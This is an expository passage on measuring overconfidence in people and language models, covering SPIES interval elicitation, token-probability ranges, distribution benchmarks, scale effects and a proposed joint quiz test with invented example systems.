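Suppose a woman estimates a town's population by recalling four similar towns. If she gives the smallest and largest populations as her range, it will cover only 60% of similar towns on average, because a sample of four usually misses the extremes. (For a sample of *n*, the average is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).) If someone instead shows her a range that covers 60% of similar towns and asks how likely it is to contain the answer, her judgment will be about right, because on average 60% of the towns she recalls will be inside it. She is therefore overprecise when she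 gives a range but well calibrated when she judges one, even though she relies on the same four memories.

Language models can still be poorly calibrated when they judge ranges. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues asked models for the chance that the truth was within a fixed distance of their guess, and the models were far too confident in the narrowest ranges.

### Wider intervals, but more confidence

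A SPIES interval can be wide even if the person answering is very sure of the answer. Suppose she is certain that a bridge opened between 1940 and 1960. If she gives that part of the range 100%, her central 90% interval is 1941–1959, or 18 years. But the form shows four other parts, and she may feel she should put something in each. If she gives each of them 3%, her interval becomes roughly 1933–1967, almost twice as wide, even though she is just as certain as before.

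Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that the earlier evidence is hard to interpret because the experiments by Haran and colleagues changed the way people answered and measured confidence from those same answers. A difference in interval width might therefore come from the answer format alone. Hu and Simmons wanted to measure everyone's confidence in the same way.

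They ran ten studies, each with about 500 to 1,800 people. Participants predicted the results of American football and basketball games, or the share of other participants who preferred one thing to another, such as Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some also gave a probability to every part of the range, some gave an ordinary interval, and some gave neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in their prediction from 1 to 9 and stated the probability that it was correct, usually defined as within three or five points of the true value. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their prediction.

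Hu and Simmons expected to confirm that the method reduces overconfidence, but mostly found the opposite. Nine of the studies had a control group whose members gave only a prediction before stating their chance of being right. In eight of these studies, people who first gave probabilities for the whole range put their chance of being right about two to five percentage points higher than the control group did, though three of these differences could have been due to chance. The remaining study found no clear effect. People in every group were overconfident. In one football study, they gave themselves a 60.5% chance of predicting a team's score to within five points, but succeeded 37.7% of the time.

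Confidence also rose when people gave the probabilities before their prediction, so a need to justify an earlier prediction does not explain the result. It made no difference whether the correct answer was extreme, such as the share of people who prefer chocolate ice cream to cheese ice cream, or close to half.

Assigning the probabilities seems to have caused the increase in confidence. In the two basketball studies, some people only ticked the parts of the range that might contain the answer, and their confidence barely changed. Others ticked the possible parts and then gave each a probability, and their stated chance of being right was about five percentage points higher than the control group's. Hu and Simmons suggest that people put most of the probability near their own prediction, see how unlikely the other answers look, and become more confident in their prediction.

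These two studies also support the suspicion about the form. More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to parts of the range they had just left unticked.

In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons compared interval widths, the intervals computed from people's probabilities were wider than ordinary ones, as Haran and colleagues had found. But when Hu and Simmons ran a separate study to test the effect on later intervals, they could not replicate it.

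The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different parts of a person's belief. Confidence in a prediction depends on how much probability lies close to it, while the width of a 90% interval depends on how much lies at the extremes. For example, someone might start out 60% sure that her prediction is within 5 points of the true value and 90% sure that it is within 12. After filling in the form, she might be 65% sure that it is within 5 points and 90% sure that it is within 18. Her confidence in the prediction would have risen even though her 90% interval had widened.

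The measures that Hu and Simmons used seem better for finding out how sure people really are. In the football study with the bet, confidence ratings and stated probabilities both correlated at 0.28 with willingness to bet. The width of people's intervals had almost no correlation with it (−0.05 for ordinary intervals and −0.11 for those computed from probabilities). But an evaluator may only want ranges that contain the truth as often as they should, and SPIES comes closer to that, whether or not its ranges reflect how sure people are.

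Measured overprecision depends heavily on the format of the question. The people who estimated the temperature in Washington looked 61 points overprecise with ordinary intervals and 16 points overprecise with SPIES. A comparison of two models, or of a model with people, is therefore fair only if both use the same format.

### Related methods in language models

No published study appears to have tested SPIES on a language model, so it is unknown whether the method would improve a model's coverage. Researchers have tried several related methods.

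The method closest in wording to SPIES comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which asked models for five estimates of a probability, each with a weight. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number, and gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5% when asked for five, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The model chose the values itself and left out everything above 5%, whereas SPIES would have required it to assign a probability to the rest of the range.

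Asking for weights also made some answers worse. On problems where Bayes's law gives the correct probability, the average error was 2.75 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for five weighted estimates than when it asked for five unweighted ones. The estimates themselves were worse, since using or ignoring the weights on the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Hu and Simmons likewise traced the harm in people to the act of assigning probabilities, but the two results may have different causes.

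A companion paper, Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that asking for five weighted estimates led to fewer answers at the extremes of the probability scale in all 15 model set-ups it tested. But in most of them, the estimates also moved less when the model received new evidence. The questions had no correct probabilities, so the study can't show whether the less extreme answers were more accurate. The paper also describes earlier work in which GPT-4 gave four candidate answers with probabilities instead of one, which made it better calibrated on two sets of questions and worse calibrated on a third.

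### Distributions from token probabilities

A researcher can sometimes get a model's probabilities without asking for them. Before a model writes each token (a word, part of a word or a short number), it computes a probability for every possible token. The answers on FermiEval are powers of ten, so the model can reply with just the exponent, such as 5 for 10⁵. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reply with only that number. They then read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, kept the tokens that were numbers, and rescaled their probabilities to total 100%.

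They then added numbers to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeded the nominal level. Suppose the model gives 60% to 5, 25% to 6, 10% to 4 and 5% to 9. The 90% set is then 4, 5 and 6, which corresponds to a range from 10⁴ to 10⁶. The 99% set also includes 9, which extends the range to 10⁹.

The table compares this method with the ranges GPT-4o-mini stated when asked, and with those same ranges after a conformal correction.

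| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Coverage was much better at every level, and at the 90% level it was only five percentage points too low. But the interval score at that level got worse, so the ranges were wider than the added coverage justified. The conformal correction had the best score at all three levels, but unlike the token method, it requires questions with known answers.

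Part of the difference may come from the prompt, because GPT-4o-mini could reason briefly before it stated a range but had to answer immediately when the researchers read its token probabilities. The token-probability method works only when the first token contains the whole answer. Epstein and colleagues could not use it on their other two commercial models because the companies did not provide enough token probabilities.

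A token probability is the chance that the model will write a number, which may differ from the probability it would give if asked whether the number is correct. If a model always writes the same wrong answer, its token probabilities will show almost no uncertainty.

### Naming a distribution

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda and colleagues had models express their beliefs as probability distributions. The benchmark has 178 questions about averages and proportions in real data, such as the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. The model chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gives the numbers that set its centre and spread, from which an evaluator can compute any quantile.

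Renda and colleagues compared these distributions with estimates from small random samples of the data. They conclude that the models' distributions were about as good as estimates from five data points. For a question about patients' average weight, this means the model did about as well as someone who knew nothing about the subject but had weighed five of the patients.

OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five samples on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the company questions and 37% of the salary questions. Against an estimate from 30 samples, it came closer on 38%, 51% and 9%. Combining the model's distribution with five samples gave a better estimate than the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

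The comparison with five samples measures accuracy, not calibration. If a model's normal distributions are well calibrated, 80% of true values will be within about 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. On the company questions, it took between two and three standard deviations to include 80% of true values, even for the best models, so they were overconfident. They were also overconfident on the health questions, but underconfident on the salary questions. In all three subjects, the models tended to guess too high, with more than a quarter of true values falling in the lowest quarter of their distributions.

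Renda and colleagues also tested o4-mini and GPT-4o with two other formats, asking for five quantiles in one and a mean and standard deviation in the other. Neither format made an important difference to accuracy or calibration. This is a reason to doubt that changing the format alone will fix a model's overprecision, but SPIES, unlike all three formats, makes the model evaluate each part of the range in turn.

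### How the scale can steer the answer

To use SPIES, an evaluator has to choose a range, and her choice gives the respondent information. In the bridge example, the range rules out every year before 1900. A model that knew nothing else could give 20% to each part, and its central 90% interval would be 1905–1995. If the true dates were spread evenly over the century, that interval would contain 90% of them. The model would be well calibrated, but only because the evaluator had given it the range.

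An evaluator who knows the answer may also put it near the middle of the scale, which hints at the answer. Both scales in the Washington experiment were centred on about 35°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. The hint doesn't seem to have helped the participants, whose midpoints were no more accurate than those of ordinary intervals. A language model might pick it up more readily. In the election experiment, Haran and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by telling participants using every method that the answers were between 1900 and 1999.

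A range can also leave out the true answer. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac that rejected any forecast of falling house prices. Average prices then fell by as much as 12% in a year. An evaluator can avoid this by making the parts at both ends of the scale open-ended, but she then has to decide how far they extend before she can compute an interval that reaches into them.

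How the range is divided into parts affects people's answers even when the range includes the truth. *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) reports large experiments in the United States and Germany in which people gave probabilities for future inflation. When the parts were moved up or down, people's forecasts moved in the same direction, and when the parts were made narrower or wider, the forecasts became narrower or wider too. The average forecast and the stated uncertainty could change by several percentage points, which is a lot for inflation. Central bank surveys often centre the scale on zero, and *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues) found that this distorted households' answers when inflation was high in 2022 and 2023.

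The effect could be much larger for quantities that might be any size. Suppose the range is 1 to 1,000 and a model with no information about the answer gives every part the same probability. Its median will be about 500 if the range is split into ten equally wide parts, but below 100 if it is split into three parts that run from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000.

Formats that don't divide the range into parts can also steer a model. One *OpenEstimate* prompt gave 0.2 to 1.0 as the typical range for the spread of a lognormal distribution. A model that simply picked a number from the middle of that range would appear to have estimated its own uncertainty.

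A model might also misunderstand what the probabilities refer to. If an evaluator asks about the average salary of nurses and offers a list of salary bands, the model might report the share of nurses in each band. That distribution would usually be much wider than the model's uncertainty about the average, so the model could look underprecise. Renda and colleagues told models to describe their uncertainty about the average rather than the variation between individuals.

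An evaluator can test for these effects by asking the same question in separate conversations with the scale moved, stretched or divided differently. If the model's intervals move with the scale, they mostly reflect the evaluator's choices rather than information about the answer.

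## Measuring all three on one system

An evaluator can measure all three errors on one system with a single test that mostly follows Moore and Healy's quiz experiment, with two changes. The opponents should be real systems that took the same quizzes, rather than characters played by the tested model, which Xu and colleagues used in their study. The test also needs separate numerical questions to measure overprecision about facts.

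### The joint test

The evaluator starts by writing the quizzes. Sixty quizzes of ten questions each would be reasonable, with 20 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard. She should set the difficulty by piloting the quizzes on systems she won't test later. If she sorted them by the tested system's own scores, quizzes where it got lucky would tend to be classed as easy and quizzes where it was unlucky as hard, which would create a hard-easy effect by itself.

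Each subject needs several quizzes. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied greatly between tasks drawn from the same data set, so a system's result on one science quiz is weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

She then chooses a pool of perhaps ten other systems, has them take every quiz, and names them in the prompt. The tested system goes through each quiz in three steps:

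1. It learns the subject and the number of questions. It gives a probability to every score from zero to ten, first for itself and then for a system drawn at random from the pool.
2. It answers the questions.
3. Before it learns its score, it gives both sets of probabilities again.

The system answers at least 100 numerical questions with central 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. Each conversation should ask for only one level, because a system asked for all three together may widen its intervals just to keep them in order.

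| Error | Calculation | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Expected own score − actual score | Quizzes |
| Overplacement | (Expected own score − expected score of the other system) − (own score − pool's average score) | Quizzes |
| Overprecision about its own score | Probability stated for a range of scores − share of ranges containing the score | Quizzes |
| Overprecision about facts | Nominal level − coverage | Numerical questions |

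The expected scores are the means of the stated distributions. The evaluator should also compute the interval score, because coverage ignores width.

Moore and Healy used the score of one random opponent. Here the evaluator can use the pool's average instead, which removes the chance variation from picking a single opponent. Li and colleagues used the average of all participants on three ten-item tests, and their overplacement results had standard deviations of about 2.4 points, compared with 3.91 on Moore and Healy's medium quizzes. The tests differed, so using the average may not explain the whole reduction.

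People learn more about themselves than about others from taking a quiz. Asking the system both before and after the quiz also shows whether it does the same. The two models in *Generalized Correctness Models* had no advantage in judging their own answers, even after extra training for the task.

### What counts as one observation

In a study of people, each person is usually one observation, whereas in a study of a single model, each quiz or numerical question is one. Repeating a quiz gives a better estimate of how the model does on that quiz, but it doesn't add another observation.

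Suppose overestimation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between quizzes and 1 point between runs of the same quiz. Running each of the 60 quizzes once gives average overestimation with a standard error of 0.23 points. Running each quiz ten times reduces the standard error only to 0.20. Spreading the same 600 runs over 600 different quizzes would reduce it to 0.07.

The standard error, however small, applies only to this system on quizzes of this kind. For a claim about language models in general, all 600 quizzes on one model count as a single observation.

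### Two invented systems

The two systems below are illustrations, not real results. Scores are out of ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, expected | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Own score, actual | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Others' score, expected | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Others' score, actual | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Overestimation | 0 | +1.5 |
| Overplacement | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 60% | 88% |

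System A predicts a score of 7.0 and scores 7.0, so its overestimation is zero. Its overplacement is (7.0 − 7.5) − (7.0 − 6.5) = −1.0, because it predicts that it will score half a point below the others but scores half a point above them.

System B overestimates its score by 8.5 − 7.0 = 1.5 points. Its overplacement is (8.5 − 8.5) − (7.0 − 6.5) = −0.5. It underplaces itself because it overestimates the others' scores by more, 8.5 − 6.5 = 2.0 points.

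An evaluator who asked only for an estimate of the score would pass A and fail B, while one who tested only the intervals would do the reverse. With 100 unrelated questions, the standard error of the coverage is about three points. A's coverage is 30 points too low, or ten standard errors. B's is two points too low, which could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 900 questions.

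A user can choose between the systems based on the task, though it makes little sense to ask which is more overconfident overall. A's estimate of its score is more useful for deciding how many answers to check, while B is the better choice for a range of likely costs. If the systems could pass work to others in the pool, both might give away tasks they would have done better themselves, and A would probably do so more often.

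A's estimates, though right on average, could also be far off on individual quizzes. Suppose A scores 9 on easy quizzes, 7 on medium ones and 5 on hard ones, but predicts 7 every time. It underestimates its score by two points on the easy quizzes and overestimates it by two on the hard ones. The evaluator should therefore report results for each difficulty separately.

She can also compare the system's forecasts with a constant guess. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) makes this comparison in a benchmark of how well models predict their own behaviour. On one task, a model that almost never changes its answer can score 0.95 by always predicting "no flip", so the benchmark measures how much the model improves on the best constant guess. In the quiz test, that guess would be the system's own average score, so a system that predicts 7 every time and averages 7 would show no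 improvement.

### What could distort the results

A system that saw the answers in training will score higher than it would on new questions, and its expected score may not rise to match. Michael and colleagues looked for signs of this in LifeEval, their test of predicted ages at death, which relies on public life tables. They had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in each of 8,261 answers drew on specific figures from those tables. The model found strong evidence of this in 22% of the answers, but in at least 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3.

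These three models also had the lowest calibration errors on LifeEval, at about three points each. Memory may have helped them, but it can't be the only way to achieve good calibration, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an error of four points and showed strong evidence of memorised data in only one answer. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no sign of memorised data. However, this left between 35 and 45 answers for each of the three models that used the tables most, and the judge could not detect memorised data that a model used without mentioning it.

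The best check is to write half the quizzes from material newer than any of the systems' training data, match the two halves in difficulty, and compare the results. The evaluator should also turn off web search. In Bittel's article, Oppenheimer points out that a chatbot asked for London's population would look it up and be rightly confident.

Small changes in wording can change a result by as much as the effect being measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probability they assigned to the words of the answer. Changing the text around the same answer shifted the gap between the two measures by about the size of the gap itself. The study tested mostly small open models on short questions, so the effect may differ in larger models. An evaluator can write three versions of each request in advance, run the whole test with each version, and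 report all three results.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models are often more confident in answers that the conversation presents as their own, so estimates made after a quiz need a further check. The evaluator can show the finished quiz to the same model in a new conversation, present it as someone else's work, and ask what score it deserves.

Models also tend to give round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence ratings from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a rating by at most 2.5 points, so it can't by itself produce a nine-point confidence gap.

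Repeating the same few confidence ratings can do more harm. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that six models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those.

In the quiz test, rounding mainly affects unlikely scores. Suppose a system gives each of the five lowest scores a 2% chance. If it rounds these to zero, 10% of its probability disappears and its range may become too narrow. If it rounds them up to 5%, they total 25% instead of 10% and the range becomes too wide.

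One check is to ask for confidence again on a different scale and see whether the distributions agree. Dai and Wang found that ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100 in every model they tested. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, whose score on a measure where 1 is ideal rose from 0.92 to 0.95. A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 steps, as many as there are multiples of 5% from 0% to 100%, so the improvement can't come from finer distinctions.

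A language model also doesn't remember earlier quizzes unless the evaluator includes them in the conversation. Moore and Healy's participants got feedback after every round and could use it in their next forecast. If a model starts each quiz afresh and is told only that the topic is science, it will give much the same forecast every time. Ten such forecasts provide little more information than one, although the ten scores are separate.

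The evaluator should run the test twice, once with fresh conversations and once with earlier scores shown. Barkan and colleagues found that only some models become less overconfident when they see their past results. A comparison with people who had feedback is fairer if the model has it too.

Another setting to record is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical. Michael and colleagues used zero for every model except o3, which required a temperature of 1, and this might partly explain any differences in o3's results. Dai and Wang used zero throughout. Neither study shows how temperature affects overconfidence, but an evaluator can test this by running some of the quizzes at two temperatures, if the developer allows it.

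A system run at temperature zero could get four out of ten every time and still have no good reason to be sure of that score in advance, so agreement between runs is not evidence that its narrow range is justified. The evaluator should judge these ranges by how often they contain the actual score over many quizzes.

Refusals can leave a test with only the easier questions, as happened with some models at low reasoning effort in the study by Hobor and colleagues. Keeping only the questions that every system answered makes a comparison fairer, but it can change the test. Michael and colleagues did this and kept 86 of their 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them, which removed some of the cases where models had expressed doubt.

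In the joint test, the simplest rule is to count a refusal on a quiz as a wrong answer and to tell the system so in advance. If the system refuses to give some intervals, the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest coverage it could have had. For example, if a system gives intervals for 75 of 100 questions and 66 of those intervals contain the true value, its coverage is 88%. If it had answered all 100, its coverage could have been between 66% and 91%.

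### Whether people have a general tendency to be overconfident

One measure would be enough if the three errors always went together. Li and colleagues tested whether overconfidence is a stable trait in people. In their first study, 381 American baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed ten strangers' weights from photographs. After each task, they estimated their own score, the average score of all participants, and how those scores were distributed. Ten months later, 138 of them repeated the tasks. In another study, 135 people predicted American football results twice, a week apart.

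| Average correlation | Between tasks | Between tasks, ten months later | Football, a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Whether someone overestimated their score on one task therefore did little to predict whether they would do so on another. The task mattered far more, with participants overestimating their scores by an average of 3.6 points when guessing weights and underestimating them by an average of 0.2 on the puzzles.

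Overprecision looks like a much more stable trait, but this may be because of how Li and colleagues measured it. They subtracted each person's estimate of the spread of everyone's scores from the actual spread. The actual spread is the same for everyone, so the correlation of 0.68 shows only that people who gave wide distributions on one task also gave wide ones on the others. Most of these distributions were too wide, so the average participant was underprecise on all three tasks.

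Two other studies compared different ways of expressing certainty. In one, 242 people identified blurred images, estimated their score, and then showed how sure they were with a rating, a bet of up to a dollar, a 90% interval and a full distribution. The average correlation between these measures was 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated respondents with consistent beliefs and similar random error. In the other study, of 163 basketball fans, the same four measures had an average correlation of 0.20, so the question format again mattered a great deal.

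Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, agree that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but they still find the stable common core mentioned in the first section. The two sets of results are compatible. If single measures correlate at only 0.12, the average of 20 of them would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of another 20. A weak general tendency can therefore be real and still be nearly useless for predicting how a person will do on one task.

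*Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports a study of 942 American adults, designed jointly by two research teams that disagreed about the answer. They used tasks on which performance was essentially random, so differences in skill could not affect the results. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li, Hale and Moore also took part in the study but see its reliance on one kind of confidence question as a weakness, because someone who habitually gives high numbers would look overconfident on every task.

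None of these correlations shows directly whether people who make one kind of error also make another. *Overconfidence is universal?* compared overplacement and overprecision in 319 people from four populations. The two had a correlation of −0.15. Lower values on the overprecision measure mean greater precision, so people who placed themselves higher were slightly more precise. With the study's measure of "true overplacement", the correlation was zero.

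### Comparing quizzes and comparing systems

No published study appears to have measured all three errors in several language models. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) is a registered comparison of people and models, but its key measure covers only overprecision. That measure will compare the spread of each stated distribution with the spread of the true distribution.

The published data allow a narrower comparison, of whether models with large confidence gaps on one test also have large gaps on another. Michael and colleagues list the average confidence and accuracy of their 11 models on each set of questions. For the five tests in which the models gave their own answers, the ten correlations between pairs of tests average 0.44. They range from about zero (reading comprehension and LifeEval) to 0.94 (reading comprehension and science). With only 11 models, a correlation below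 about 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and three of the ten are above that level.

There is some sign that certain models are generally overconfident, at least on similar tests, but the type of test can matter more than the model. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on reading comprehension. All these figures come from item confidence, so they can't show whether the three errors occur together.

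Once someone runs the joint test on several systems, they can calculate two correlations between overestimation and overplacement, and the two can have opposite signs. Two more invented systems illustrate this.

| Overestimation, overplacement | Easy quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| System X | −1.0, +0.5 | +1.0, −0.5 |
| System Y | 0.0, +1.5 | +2.0, +0.5 |

Each system's overestimation is two points higher on hard quizzes than on easy ones, and its overplacement is one point lower. The two measures are therefore negatively correlated across quizzes, as in Moore and Healy's experiment. But Y is one point higher than X on both measures at both levels of difficulty, so the correlation across systems is positive.

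The correlation across quizzes shows how a system's errors change with the task. For example, a system that underplaces itself on hard work may overplace itself on easy work. An evaluator can calculate this correlation for a single model. The correlation across systems shows whether systems more prone to one error are also more prone to the other. Buyers need to know this before they rely on a single measure to choose between systems, and finding it out requires testing several models.

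An evaluator comparing systems should calculate overestimation from half of the quizzes and overplacement from the other half, because an unluckily low score on a quiz raises both.
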